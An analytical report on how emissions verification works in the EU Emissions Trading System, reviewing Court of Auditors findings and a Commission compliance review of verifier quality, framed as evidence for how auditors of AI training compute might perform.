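# Evidence on the quality of verification under the EU Emissions Trading System, and what it predicts for audits of AI training compute

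## How emissions are verified in the EU carbon market

The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) is a cap-and-trade carbon market that has covered power stations and heavy industry in Europe since 2005 and now also covers aviation and shipping. The EU issues a limited and shrinking number of allowances, each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, and every company in the system must hand back one allowance for each tonne it emits. According to the European Commission's report on *the functioning of the European carbon market in 2024* (2025), the system applies in the 27 member states, in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and to power plants in Northern Ireland. It covers about 40% of the EU's emissions.

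Companies calculate their own emissions, and an accredited private firm checks the figure before it reaches the regulator. A company that understates its emissions by a tonne saves the price of an allowance, so the market depends on that check. The European Commission (2022) told companies that the aim is to ensure that "a tonne emitted is a tonne reported". Accredited auditors could similarly check AI developers' reports of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European record is evidence of how such auditors might perform.

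### One yearly cycle

For example, a paper mill with a gas boiler that emits 100,000 tonnes of CO2 a year is an installation, and the company that runs it is the operator. The operator needs a permit, as well as a monitoring plan approved by the competent authority, which is the national or regional regulator. The plan specifies which meters to use, which factors convert fuel use into emissions, and how readings get from the boiler house into the final report. Because the regulator approves the plan in advance, the operator can't pick whichever method gives the lowest figure that year. Most operators calculate their emissions by multiplying the amount of fuel by factors for its energy and carbon content. The European Commission reported that only 274 installations, 3.2% of the total, measured gases continuously in 2024.

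Monitoring runs from January to December. The operator then compiles its emissions report, and the verifier, the accredited firm, checks it. The Accreditation and Verification Regulation (AVR) sets out the steps, and its current version is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018). The verifier starts with a strategic analysis of the site and its monitoring plan, followed by a risk analysis of where errors could arise and whether the operator's own controls would stop them. It uses both to plan how to test controls and sample data. At the mill, its auditors would trace reported gas use back to meter readings, compare the total with outside data such as invoices, redo the calculations and look for odd jumps between years. They also visit the site to see whether the monitoring plan leaves out any source of emissions. The verifier can skip the visit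 to small or simple installations in some years, but not three years in a row.

The verifier tells the operator about any errors, and the operator has to correct them. A reviewer who took no part in the verification then reads the whole file. After this review, the verifier issues its verification report to the operator, who sends it to the competent authority with the emissions report by 31 March. The verifier also keeps a fuller working record, the internal verification documentation, which the authority sees only if it asks.

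The competent authority reviews each emissions report and the verifier's opinion on it. If the report is late, breaks the monitoring rules or comes with a negative opinion, the authority makes its own conservative estimate of the emissions. The operator must surrender one allowance for each verified tonne of emissions by 30 September. An operator that falls short pays a penalty of €100, indexed for inflation, for each tonne not covered, and still owes the missing allowances.

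### Who hires the verifier, and who watches it

The operator chooses the verifier and pays it. Under the AVR, their commercial contract must let the verifier charge for extra time if the data prove more complicated than expected or contain errors. An operator with untidy records can therefore face a larger bill because the verifier did its job. The European Commission intended verifiers to compete for this work, and one stated purpose of harmonised rules was "a competitive market for verifiers".

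Several rules protect the verifier's independence, although they don't remove the fee. The European Commission's text in force from January 2025 bars common ownership and shared management between verifier and operator. A firm that helped design an operator's monitoring or draft its report cannot then verify that report. A lead auditor who has verified the same installation for five consecutive years must take a three-year break from it. The firm may continue, but it must consider the risk to its impartiality each year that it returns.

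A national accreditation body, separate from the competent authority, decides who may act as a verifier and for which industries. Accreditation lasts at most five years. Every year the body visits the verifier's premises, reads a sample of its internal files and watches some of its auditors at work. It can suspend, withdraw or narrow an accreditation. Accreditation bodies share a manual, the European co-operation for Accreditation's *EA document for accreditation of Verification Bodies* (2022), and a verifier that departs from it must show that it meets the requirements in an equivalent way. The competent authority must tell the accreditation body each year what it has found about a verifier in its own checks. Accreditation in one participating country is valid in all the others, and six countries had only foreign verifiers in 2024.

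The market for verification is small. According to the European Commission's *Technical information* (2025), the statistical companion to its market report, the system covered 8,704 installations in 2024, and accreditation bodies in 23 countries had accredited 94 verifiers for installations, including 17 in Germany. That averages about 93 installations and 11 million tonnes of emissions per verifier. The true averages are probably a little lower, because the verifier count omits Italy, a large market.

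Installations also differ greatly in size. The 4,872 that emit less than 25,000 tonnes a year each make up 56% of installations but can account for at most about 12% of emissions. The 567 largest emit over 500,000 tonnes each and must account for more than a quarter. A percentage of installations or verification files can therefore represent a very different percentage of emissions.

### What a verifier concludes and what it records

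A verifier gives its opinion with reasonable assurance, which the European Commission defines as a "high but not absolute" level of assurance that the emissions report is free from material misstatement. No percentage is attached to it. The underlying idea comes from financial auditing. Verification risk, the chance that a verifier approves a report that is materially wrong, depends on inherent risk (how prone the data are to error), control risk (how likely the operator's own checks are to let the error through) and detection risk (how likely the verifier is to miss it). The AVR leaves the formula open, but financial auditors commonly write it as a product:

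verification risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that the mill's raw data contains a material error and a 0.4 chance that the mill's controls miss it. A verifier willing to accept a 5% overall risk that such an error goes undetected would need a detection risk (the chance that its own checks miss the error) of no more than 0.25, since 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05. It would therefore have to catch at least three in four of the material errors that the controls miss. If the mill's data were less prone to error or its controls were better, the verifier could test less and reach the same level of assurance.

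A misstatement is an omission, misrepresentation or error in the reported data, not counting the measurement uncertainty that the rules permit. It is material if, alone or combined with others, it exceeds a set share of total emissions or could change how the competent authority treats the report. The share is 5% for installations emitting up to 500,000 tonnes a year and 2% for larger ones. The threshold is therefore 5,000 tonnes for the mill, which emits 100,000 tonnes a year, and 100,000 tonnes for a power station that emits 5 million. Verifiers may also treat a smaller error as material because of its nature or circumstances.

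Other findings concern the operator's procedures more than its calculations. A non-conformity is a departure from the permit or the approved monitoring plan, such as a mill skipping the yearly meter calibration its plan requires. Non-compliance is a breach of the EU's Monitoring and Reporting Regulation, and the verifier must report it even if the authority approved a plan containing the fault. A recommendation for improvement covers a practice that could be better, such as staff copying a reading by hand. The AVR also uses "non-conformity" for faults in the verifier's own work, and a count of these verifier non-conformities does not measure faults by operators.

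The verifier declares the emissions report satisfactory unless material misstatements remain, it lacked the evidence to judge, or non-conformities leave the data too unclear. Smaller uncorrected errors do not block a satisfactory opinion, but the verifier must describe them in the verification report. Errors that the operator corrected in time need appear only in the internal verification documentation. A verification report that lists no errors can therefore mean that the operator was careful, that the verifier found a large error and the operator fixed it, or that everyone missed a large error.

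### How the rules changed

During Phase I (2005–2007) and Phase II (2008–2012), countries had broad discretion over how they accredited verifiers and what they required of them. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, later found weaknesses in Phase II files. The first Accreditation and Verification Regulation (AVR), *Commission Regulation (EU) No 600/2012* (2012), set common rules from the start of Phase III in 2013. The European Commission added guidance and templates so that countries would interpret it the same way.

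The Commission replaced that regulation in December 2018, saying that experience had shown a need to improve, clarify and simplify it. The new text applied to emissions from 2019 onwards. A 2020 amendment introduced the five-year limit for lead auditors at installations. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1321* (2024) extended verification to large municipal waste incinerators and to ETS2, a separate market for fuels used in buildings and road transport. It also required verifiers to state when and why they made a site visit by video link.

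The latest change, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1192* (2025), covers companies' climate-neutrality reports, further checks on alternative fuels, and aviation's non-CO2 warming effects. In a small departure from the usual model, an airline's report on those non-CO2 effects counts as verified without a verifier's separate examination if the Commission's software fills it in and the airline has not changed the input data.

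Amendments since 2018 have not changed the core of the system for installations. Operators still report their emissions and hire a verifier, who must reach reasonable assurance using the 5% and 2% thresholds. Evidence from Phase II calls for more caution because verifiers then worked under national rules that no longer apply.

### Three meanings of "quality"

"Good verification" can mean that the verifier followed the prescribed procedure, that the verifier would have caught a material error if there had been one, or that the reported tonnes were right. The AVR includes a version of each. Verifiers must follow documented procedures, aim at reasonable assurance, and leave users with a report that represents emissions faithfully. Verification can meet one of these standards and fail another, and each needs different evidence.

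Procedure is the easiest aspect of verification to document because the AVR requires verifiers to keep internal records that let an accreditation body judge whether their work followed the regulation. An inspector can check the file for a risk analysis, the reasons for the choice of sample and a record of any site visit, without knowing how much gas the site burned. Such an inspection doesn't establish whether the reported emissions are correct. They may be correct even when a missing risk analysis breaches the regulation, and a complete file may record thorough checks of the wrong things.

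The detection rate is harder to measure. The files may show how many errors a verifier caught, but not what share of all the errors that was. To estimate the share, somebody has to send a second team to the same installation, or plant errors and see how many the verifier catches. The count alone is not enough, because a verifier may report few errors either because its clients made few or because it missed many.

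Judging accuracy requires knowing the true emissions, and usually nobody does. The mill's emissions are easy to check because its gas supplier also has a meter and an interest in billing correctly. The AVR accordingly allows verifiers to skip some visits to smaller installations that burn only natural gas through meters subject to legal control. A plant whose emissions depend on the carbon content of mixed waste or raw materials may have no such counterparty, in which case an outside check relies on the operator's own samples and laboratory results. Even a report with no misstatement can differ from the true emissions, because the definition of a misstatement excludes the uncertainty that the monitoring rules allow.

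The European Commission found that operators responsible for over 99% of emissions from power generation, manufacturing and aviation met their obligations on time in the 2024 cycle. This figure, the best known about the system, is good evidence that companies file their reports and surrender allowances for the tonnes they report. It does not show whether the reports are accurate, because it would be the same if every report were 10% too low and no one noticed.

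Accurate reports would also not prove that verifiers are good at finding errors. If 10% of one country's emissions reports contain a material error before verification and verifiers catch half of them, 5% of the final reports are wrong. If only 2% of another country's reports contain such an error and verifiers catch none, 2% of the final reports are wrong. Someone judging by final reports alone would rank the second country's verifiers higher, even though they caught nothing. A correct ranking requires data on both the errors verifiers caught, which are in their internal files, and the errors they missed, which can only be found by checking the reports again.

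## What the European Court of Auditors found in verification files

The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, examined some of these files for the years 2008 to 2012 in *Integrita a uplatňovanie systému EU ETS* (2015; in English, *The integrity and implementation of the EU ETS*, Special Report 6/2015). The Court concluded that the European Commission and the member states had not managed the system adequately in all respects. Much of the report concerns fraud, trading rules and the electronic registry that holds allowances. Only a few pages cover verification, and there the Court mainly criticizes the competent authorities for doing too little to check verifiers' work.

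### What the auditors read

The European Court of Auditors chose seven countries for the volume and type of their emissions: Germany, Greece, Spain, France, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom, then still a member. Its staff visited the competent authorities in five of them and worked from documents for Greece and Spain. They read the authorities' files on 150 installations across the seven countries, 20 of them in France, and analysed compliance data from the EU's log of allowance transactions. The audit did not cover aviation.

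The auditors did not visit the installations, because the Court had no right of access to them. They could not re-read a meter or resample a fuel, so the audit gives no estimate of how many tonnes operators misreported or how many errors verifiers missed. They could only check whether an authority's file contained evidence that the verifier had done its job. These files normally held the emissions report and the verification report, but not the internal verification documentation. A verifier could therefore have done thorough work that the file did not show, and the auditors' complaints about missing evidence are mainly about how little the regulators knew.

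The sample of 150 covers little more than 1% of the roughly 11,000 installations then in the system. It can show that a weakness existed, but it is a poor basis for estimating how common the weakness was. The Court also gives almost no counts for its findings about verifiers, and refers instead to "most" countries or "many" cases. It did report that in nine of the 150 cases, or 6%, operators had surrendered more credits from emission-cutting projects abroad than their national limits allowed. A similar count of verification reports without findings would have been much more informative than "most" or "many".

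### Late and lightly checked monitoring plans

Verifiers check an emissions report against the approved monitoring plan, so a bad plan weakens verification. The European Court of Auditors found weak approval procedures in most of the countries. France had no national method for analysing plans, and two inspectors in the same region might analyse them differently. Polish local authorities did only an administrative check of a plan's basic elements and did not otherwise establish that the plan matched the plant. In the first half of Phase II, some German federal states approved whole plans while others approved only departures from the EU guidelines. The Federal Administrative Court required a common approach in a 2010 ruling.

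Spain, Italy and Greece were up to two years late in approving Phase II monitoring plans. The Commission adopted the Phase II guidelines in July 2007, which the authorities said left too little time to turn them into national rules and include new plans in permits. They formally approved some plans only in 2010. By then, the operators concerned had been reporting under Phase II for two years without an approved Phase II plan for verifiers to check their reports against.

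### Findings that came back and findings that never appeared

Phase II had no common template for verification reports, and verifiers and countries developed many formats of their own. The European Court of Auditors could not always tell from a report what the verifier had found or concluded. Some reports described findings too briefly to be useful, or did not say whether the operator had dealt with the previous year's findings.

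In most of the seven countries, the auditors found that verifiers had repeated the same findings year after year, with no adequate explanation of the cause or of any action taken. In most countries, they also found no evidence that the competent authority had acted on these findings. Some operators had left required data out of their calculations. Others had not calibrated meters or scales on time, or had used a laboratory without the right accreditation.

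Such faults could have no effect on the reported tonnes, or a large one. A weighbridge overdue for calibration may still be accurate. But if it weighs all of a plant's coal and reads 6% low, reported emissions will be about 6% too low, which is above the 5% materiality threshold for a smaller installation. The files could not show which had happened. A repeated finding does show that the verifier noticed a fault and recorded it more than once. In such a case, the failure lay with the operator for not fixing the fault and with the authority for allowing this.

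In most of the countries, the European Court of Auditors also found many cases in which verifiers reported no findings, even though the installation was large and complex or its operator had fairly little experience of monitoring emissions. These reports are harder to interpret. The auditors' suspicion of them is reasonable. A refinery has many meters and fuel streams, errors can occur in any of them, and even a recommendation for improvement counts as a finding, so a year with no findings should be unusual. But the auditors could not confirm their suspicion without a second verification of the same sites.

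The contrast between Italy and the UK is weaker evidence than it looks. Italian verifiers used standard forms and in most cases reported no findings, whereas British verifiers reported findings in most cases. If each country contributed about 20 installations, as France did, "most" could mean anything from 11 to 20. Suppose 11 British files and 9 Italian ones contained findings. If verifiers in both countries reported findings half the time, a gap at least that large would occur by chance in more than 60% of samples. If the counts were 17 and 3, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The Court didn't publish the count for either country. Even a large gap could mean that British verifiers looked harder, that they recorded more minor issues, or that Italian operators kept better records.

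The forms affected the counts. Germany's highly automated electronic system showed each verifier's opinion clearly but gave no detail about the methods or work behind it. The form had no text field for checking what the operator had done about the previous year's findings. It also had none for recommendations, so a count of German recommendations would have been low however good the verifiers were. Italy's reports were highly standardised but mostly empty, which suggests that a template alone doesn't solve the problem.

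The French evidence is the best in the audit because it compares two documents by the same verifier about the same job. French authorities received a short statement in which the verifier gave reasonable assurance and noted any comments or non-conformities. The European Court of Auditors found that some verifiers never reported any issue in these statements, even when their own internal verification documentation contained findings. Some of the omissions may have been innocent, if the operator had corrected the fault before the verifier wrote its statement, but that explanation is less convincing for a verifier that never reported anything. The Court does not say how many verifiers were involved or how serious the omitted findings were, so the effect on reported tonnes of emissions is unknown.

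### An Italian operator changes its verifier

The audit briefly describes an anonymous Italian case. For the first three years, the verifier reported many findings at the installation. The file did not show how the operator had addressed them, whether it had addressed them all, or whether the competent authority had intervened. The operator hired a new verifier for the 2010 reporting year, and that verifier reported no findings.

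The operator may have changed verifiers to get a more lenient one. It was free to do so, it had a motive after three years of criticism, and the criticism ended with the change.

Other explanations fit the file just as well. The operator may have fixed the faults. Italy was among the countries that approved monitoring plans late, some as late as 2010. If the earlier findings arose because the installation had no approved plan, they would have disappeared once it got one. The new verifier may have missed problems because it did not know the plant, which would be poor work but not collusion. It may also have found errors and had the operator correct them before it wrote its report. The operator may have changed verifiers because the first one raised its price.

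The clean report is also weaker evidence of shopping for a lenient verifier than it first appears, because clean reports were normal in Italy. If verifiers there reported nothing in more than half of all cases, an operator that picked its new verifier blindly had a better than even chance of a clean report. Choosing a lenient verifier could at most have made one certain, so the clean report is less than twice as likely if the operator was shopping as it is if the operator was not. Someone who knew only about the three years of findings and the change of verifier, and who put the chance of shopping at one in five (odds of 1 to 4), should therefore end up below one in three (odds of 1 to 2) after seeing the clean report. This calculation assumes that a clean report depended more on the verifier's habits than on the state of the plant. If this plant was in much worse condition than most, an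 honest verifier would have been less likely to pass it without comment, and the clean report would be stronger evidence of shopping.

An investigator could narrow this down with both verifiers' internal verification documentation, the operator's calibration records and its reasons for changing verifier. A fresh verification of the 2010 emissions report would be better still. To show a pattern, a study would have to cover many installations and compare findings before and after a change of verifier with findings at installations that kept the same one. Only a study that varied who hires and pays the auditor could show that payment by the client was the cause.

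The case is stronger evidence about the regulator. An authority that receives critical verification reports for three years, then one with no findings from a new verifier, has good reason to ask for that verifier's working papers, whatever the operator's motives. The European Court of Auditors reported that no authority in the seven countries used its power to request such papers in order to assess a verifier.

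### Whose job it was to check the verifiers

Competent authorities relied heavily on verifiers for their confidence in emissions reports. Yet the European Court of Auditors found no competent authority that specifically checked the quality and content of verification reports and related documents. The authorities considered such checks the accreditation bodies' responsibility.

Accreditation bodies were badly placed to judge verifiers alone. They could assess a verifier's internal verification documentation, but they needed to know which emissions reports looked odd to choose which files to examine, and only the competent authorities had direct and complete access to the verified reports. In Germany, Poland and the UK, the authorities and accreditation bodies did not cooperate enough or regularly tell each other how complete and how good the verification reports were. The authorities thought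 somebody else was judging the reports, while the accreditation bodies saw only part of the verifiers' output. Some of the French verifiers who kept problems out of their statements could have gone on doing so for years under such an arrangement.

In Italy, by contrast, the national competent authority approved verifiers itself. It drew up a list of 23 but did not regularly assess the quality of their work or supervise them afterwards. In the case of the changed verifier, the same authority had therefore approved both firms and read the file, and it had every document it needed to connect the two. Giving one office both jobs evidently did not ensure that it did them. Italy dropped this model in Phase III.

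The European Court of Auditors partly blamed the EU's own rules. The ETS Directive set minimum competence requirements for verifiers, and the accompanying guidelines defined "verifier" and "accreditation" and told countries to take account of guidance from European co-operation for Accreditation. The Court believed that because these rules left countries discretion, operators faced different requirements across the EU and verification gave less assurance than it should have.

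Little of this reached the Commission. Italy sent it no Article 21 reports for 2010, 2011 or 2012, and France sent its 2012 report only after the auditors had asked about it. During Phase II, the Commission itself published none of the yearly implementation reports that the directive required. It had helped to set up a compliance forum where national authorities could exchange information, but on average fewer than six attended each meeting, mostly the same ones.

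### Rotation, side work and site inspections

None of the seven countries required verifiers to rotate, so a verification firm could keep the same client indefinitely. The European Court of Auditors regarded this as a missed chance to strengthen independence. In the Italian case, however, the findings stopped when a new verifier arrived. Rotation ends a relationship that may have become too comfortable, but as long as the operator picks the next verifier, it can use each change to pick a more lenient one.

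The auditors found possible conflicts of interest in France and Poland. Some verifiers had helped write the monitoring plan for an installation whose emissions they verified, or had done related work such as inspecting installations for the competent authority. A verifier that helped write the plan may have to admit its own mistake to report a fault in it. One that inspects for the authority and verifies for the operator is paid by two clients who may want different answers. The Court does not say how many cases it found or that any of these verifiers approved a wrong figure.

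Site inspections by the authorities could have caught some of what verifiers missed, but EU law did not require them and they were rare. Of the five countries the European Court of Auditors visited, only the UK carried out inspections specifically for the EU ETS. Officials in Germany, France and Poland visited the same plants to check permits, waste or pollution, which they treated as higher priorities, but did not check emissions trading during those visits. Regional authorities in Germany and Spain sometimes accompanied verifiers on their site visits.

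The UK was also the only one of the seven with central statistics. The share of installations it inspected each year fell from about 5% in 2008, when Phase II began, to about 1% in 2012, when it ended. At the 2012 rate, an average installation could expect a visit once every 100 years.

Such rates deter very little by themselves. Suppose an operator gains an amount G by understating its emissions, an inspection always exposes it, and nothing else does. With a yearly chance of inspection p, cheating stops paying once the fine F, on top of repaying the gain, satisfies

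F > G × (1 − p) / p

At 5% the fine has to exceed 19 times the gain, and at 1% it has to exceed 99 times. Operators also faced their verifier and the authority's desk checks, so these calculations exaggerate the temptation to misreport, but they show how much deterrence depended on the verifier. Penalties varied widely. French law allowed fines of up to €75,000 and six months in prison for breaking the monitoring and reporting rules, while a British court could impose a fine of up to £5,000 on summary conviction, more after a full trial, and up to two years in prison. The Court could not judge whether these penalties worked, because neither the countries nor the Commission kept complete figures on them.

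### Recommendations and official replies

The European Court of Auditors asked the Commission to consider further changes to the rules on monitoring, reporting and verification, and to require authorities to improve their enforcement so that it gave assurance about the quality of the controls. It told member states to set up effective controls, including inspections, and to improve the exchange of information between competent authorities and accreditation bodies. It also told them to send their yearly reports on time and publish results regularly.

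Nothing in this list changes the fact that operators choose and pay their verifiers, or calls for rotation. The five-year limit for lead auditors came later and, according to European Accreditation's *Question about Rotation of EU ETS Lead Verifiers*, counts only verifications that began after 1 January 2021. The earliest compulsory breaks therefore fell in 2026, eleven years after the audit.

In its replies to the European Court of Auditors, the Commission accepted both recommendations addressed to it and said that the 2012 regulation had already dealt with the weaknesses. Phase III had introduced a single template with compulsory content. Operators now had to send the competent authority an improvement report on the non-conformities and recommendations their verifier had recorded, a requirement meant to stop the same findings from recurring every year. The Commission named two warning signs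 that accreditation bodies should look for when supervising verifiers: a verifier that never reports non-conformities or recommendations, and a mismatch between a verifier's internal documentation and its verification report. These match what the auditors had seen in Italy and France. The Commission also agreed that a verifier who helps to prepare an installation's monitoring plan has a conflict of interest, and said that accreditation bodies should deal with it.

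The Commission disagreed with the auditors about how much authorities should check for themselves. It wrote that some checking of verified reports was reasonable to expect, but that the directive did not explicitly require it and that repeating verification in full would be counterproductive and expensive. It also said that verifiers were more competent than regulators to verify reports. It defended the lack of compulsory inspections by saying that authorities should decide where and when visits were most productive and should avoid duplicating the verifier's role.

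The Court had not asked for every report to be verified twice, which weakens the argument about cost. Repeating one verification in 50 would mean 220 repeats a year across 11,000 installations and add roughly 2% to the total cost. If 5% of verified reports still contained a material error, a random sample of that size would typically place the rate between 2% and 8%, a far better estimate than the file review could provide. The repeats would require access to the sites, and the competence that the Commission thought regulators lacked, so authorities would probably have to hire other verifiers.

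The European Commission later moved slightly towards the Court's position on inspections. In guidance for competent authorities, it mentioned the auditors' call for more inspections, described them as widely accepted best practice, and advised authorities to use them to supplement verifiers' work. It also noted that neither the ETS Directive nor the regulations under it require inspections.

National governments responded in the Council of the European Union's *Special Report No 06/2015 from the European Court of Auditors* (2015). Ministers noted that many of the Phase III improvements addressed the Court's concerns, and that the stronger and more uniform rules on monitoring, verification and accreditation "should lead to improved implementation during phase 3". This was a forecast, and they cited no results from verification under the new rules. The Court had none either, because its review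 of how countries ran the system covered only Phase II. Both institutions may well have been right that the 2012 regulation fixed much of what the auditors had found, but in 2015 the support for that view was the text of the regulation, which could not show whether practice had improved after 2013.

### No second audit of verifiers

The Court's later climate audits have covered subjects other than ETS verifiers. Special Report 18/2020 examined the free allowances that companies receive under the EU ETS. The audit summarised in *EU reports well on greenhouse gas emissions but needs better insight* comes closer. It assessed whether the Commission properly checked the quality of greenhouse gas inventories, but these are totals for whole countries and have a separate checking process. *EU's 2030 climate and energy targets at risk* (EUbusiness, 2023) covers a report on progress towards the EU's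 climate targets, and *European Court of Auditors casts doubt on effectiveness* (Agence Europe) describes work from April 2026 on a proposed fund for heavy industry.

The Phase II files in the 2015 report cover emissions only up to 2012. The findings about missing templates and unclear accreditation rules are the most dated, because EU law now covers both. The Italian case is less dated, because an operator can still hire a new verifier after three years of problems.

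## What the Commission's compliance reviews found

The European Commission already had a first account of how the new rules were working when ministers predicted that they would improve verification. *Fourth ETS MRAV Compliance Review* (Larkin, Sachweh and colleagues, 2015) examined the 2013/14 cycle, the first in which verifiers worked under the Accreditation and Verification Regulation (AVR). "MRAV" stands for monitoring, reporting, accreditation and verification. The Commission hired two consultancies, Ecofys and Ricardo-AEA, to do the review, which went to national governments marked confidential.

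The review is good evidence that verification became more uniform and better documented after 2012, but much weaker evidence about whether verifiers caught the important errors, because it relies mostly on self-reports from verifiers and their supervisors.

### Verification in its first year

IMPEL, an informal network of European environmental regulators, asked its members about verification in July and August 2006, a few months after operators filed their first verified reports. *Options and Proposals for Consistency* (Skinner, Bowyer and Anderson, 2007) summarises the answers. The great majority of reports arrived before the March deadline. Verifiers refused to approve only a few, though they approved many with comments, and most regulators were fairly pleased with the reports.

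Regulators also spent more time on verification than they had expected. In many countries, the first round led to large numbers of applications to change permits. Some operators had misunderstood the monitoring guidelines, and others had used methods other than those in their monitoring plans. In some cases the verifier found additional sources of emissions. Verifiers therefore caught faults in their first year, including gaps in permits that regulators had already issued, but Skinner and colleagues don't say how many.

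Some countries let verifiers work under a temporary "accreditation light" to get the system running, and planned to end it in 2007. Regulators wanted verifiers across Europe to interpret materiality and the other requirements more consistently and to write better opinion statements, but many opposed identical rules everywhere. The regulators were also willing to let operators of small installations that met certain criteria declare their own emissions.

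### Interviews in 31 countries and 150 files

The consultants put a questionnaire to competent authorities, national accreditation bodies and verifiers in the 28 countries then in the EU and in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. They tested the questionnaire, which had 193 questions in draft, on the German authorities in May 2014. They visited 14 countries and interviewed people in the other 17 by telephone or video.

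Larkin and colleagues also read documents on 150 installations and aircraft operators, about five per country, to confirm what interviewees had said about matters such as the use of templates and the completeness of reports. They picked cases mainly from steel, nitric acid, bulk organic chemicals, ceramics and aviation, and stated that the selection was not statistically significant. The European Court of Auditors read the same number of files, but from only seven countries.

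Five files are too few to show much about a country. If one file in ten has a particular fault, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that five files drawn at random will all be free of it. The consultants reviewed official documents: the permit, the monitoring plan, the emissions report and the verification report. For airlines, they listed only the monitoring plan and the emissions report. They listed no internal verification documentation for any operator, and had no installation verified a second time. Like the Court's audit, the review therefore could not measure how many errors verifiers had missed.

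### What verifiers said had changed

Most verifiers welcomed the AVR, which put the requirements in one document, defined the terms and set out what a verifier had to record. Verifiers from 26 countries found the Commission's guidance useful. All the verifiers interviewed used checklists or templates, although each firm had its own. At least 11 countries used the Commission's template for verification reports, which had no equivalent in Phase II, and four said they used their own format.

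Larkin and colleagues asked verifiers about each group of rules in turn:

| Subject of the rules | Reported a change or improvement | Reported none |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of terms | 23 | 5 |
| Checks before signing a contract | 10 | 19 |
| Time allocated to the job | 14 | 12 |
| Information supplied by the operator | 13 | 17 |
| Strategic and risk analysis | 11 | 16 |
| Verification plan | 15, plus 5 on sampling only | 13 |

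The rows have different totals because some figures are numbers of verifiers and others are numbers of countries, and the consultants interviewed more than one verifier in several countries.

The right-hand column is hard to interpret. A verifier may have reported no change because it already met the new standard, or because it continued to fall short of it. The consultants accepted verifiers' claims that they had already been making the pre-contract checks the AVR required, and concluded that these firms had not needed to improve. Verifiers from 21 countries also said that a second person had reviewed their work before the AVR made this compulsory. That may well be true, but confirming it would have required the firms' files from 2012.

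The rules on time affect quality most directly, because a verifier that runs out of paid hours has a reason to stop checking. Verifiers from 11 countries said these rules had changed how they planned their work and helped them justify more hours to clients where necessary. Nine or ten verifiers had charged for extra time, which the AVR requires contracts to allow. Another 11 had the clause in their contracts but had not yet needed it.

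Six verifiers, however, said or implied that they could not charge more even if a job needed more time, because competitors were cheap and some clients would refuse to pay. If a ten-day job takes 13 days and the client pays for ten, the verifier's daily fee falls by 23%. The firm can accept the lower fee or skip the last three days. Larkin and colleagues reminded these verifiers that the clause was compulsory, which is correct, but the right to charge more is of little use to a firm that expects to lose the client by using it.

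Accreditation bodies could counter this pressure by requiring verifiers to plan enough time, and all but one said they checked this. The consultants found that the bodies checked it in very different ways, and recommended that they agree on what "sufficient time" meant. Until then, a verifier with a lenient accreditation body could plan fewer days and offer a lower price. Because accreditation is valid in every participating country, that verifier could also underbid stricter firms abroad.

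### Errors that verifiers raised too late

The consultants thought the system worked well overall, but they warned that "well-oiled processes do not necessarily always ensure that accuracy will prevail". A verifier can complete every prescribed step and still approve a wrong total. For example, if a paper mill's monitoring plan leaves out its second boiler and the verifier does not notice, every later document will show the same figure, which will be too low.

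At least four countries confirmed that verifiers, in their first round under the AVR, had found faults in monitoring plans that the authorities had already approved, in particular missing sources of emissions. Verifiers had listed such faults among the improvements that operators should make. Larkin and colleagues thought that some of the faults should have been found and resolved earlier, and that operators should as far as possible correct them during verification, before the report reaches the authority. They called this a cause for concern and advised accreditation bodies to be particularly strict about the quality of verifiers' work.

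The evidence is partly to the verifiers' credit. Authorities said that verifiers had found mistakes in the authorities' own approvals, which is credible because the authorities had no reason to invent them. The missing sources were often very small, such as diesel generators. A generator that burns 10,000 litres a year emits about 27 tonnes of CO2, or 0.03% of the total for a mill that emits 100,000 tonnes. But these were only the sources that verifiers had found, and nobody searched the same sites for sources they had missed.

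Many countries also reported, through a joint working group on accreditation and verification, that verifiers put findings in the wrong category, confusing misstatements, non-conformities, non-compliance and recommendations for improvement. The category can affect the consequences for the operator. Six authorities said they had replaced an operator's figure with their own estimate because the verification report listed small misstatements that the operator had not corrected. If the verifier had recorded the same error as a recommendation, the operator would only have had to report on how it would improve. A wrong category may be an honest mistake or a favour to a client, but either way it makes counts of each type of finding less reliable.

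Verifiers also described weaknesses in operators' work. Six had found controls against missing data that did not work, and five had found controls that operators had not put into practice. Some verifiers found that operators lacked a proper plan for sampling fuels and materials or did not follow the one they had. Others had to verify emissions before the authority had approved the monitoring plan, a problem the Court had found in Phase II. One authority complained of persistent and sometimes intentional rule-breaking by a steel company. The review does not mention whether the company's verifier had reported it.

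In one country, the authority found that a verifier had done two verifications in sectors it was not accredited for, and the authority made its own conservative estimate of the emissions. In 27 of the 31 countries, authorities said that suitably accredited verifiers had checked every report. This suggests that verifiers were usually formally eligible, which anyone can check by comparing a verifier's certificate with the type of plant, but it is little evidence about errors that take technical judgement to find.

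### What the authorities checked

Twenty-three of the 31 competent authorities said they checked every emissions report and verification report for consistency. The other eight checked only some or none, and at least six of them covered less than half. One authority checked none because it lacked the resources, and another because it trusted the verifiers. Nine or ten authorities (the review gives both figures) had no formal procedure for these checks, so the result could depend on which official did the work.

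Most consistency checks compared documents from the operator and its verifier. Twenty authorities compared the emissions report with the verification report, and 17 compared it with the monitoring plan. Only seven used the data behind the operator's free allowances, and three used inspection results. A few looked at past emissions or checked whether the reported fuel use was plausible. Comparing documents catches copying errors and missing pages, but it doesn't catch the mill's second boiler if both the operator and the verifier left it out.

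The Court found that none of the seven authorities it examined specifically checked the quality of verification reports. The answers from 2014 are consistent with this, since an official can confirm that two totals match without asking how the verifier reached its opinion. Authorities may also have started to check more after 2012.

Some authorities that checked only a sample of reports chose the sample badly. Three read the reports on which verifiers had commented, along with those that were incomplete or showed other discrepancies. Under that rule, verifiers that never comment get the least attention, although the Commission regarded such verifiers as a warning sign. Another authority used much better criteria. It selected all the largest emitters, operators with a poor record and at least one report from every verifier. However, it also selected reports showing large increases in emissions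 but not those showing large decreases, even though an operator that starts to understate its emissions will show a decrease.

Larkin and colleagues advised authorities with few staff to examine a sample of reports in depth, covering every operator within about four years, rather than skim every report every year. That is sensible, because superficial checks will miss the same kinds of error in every report.

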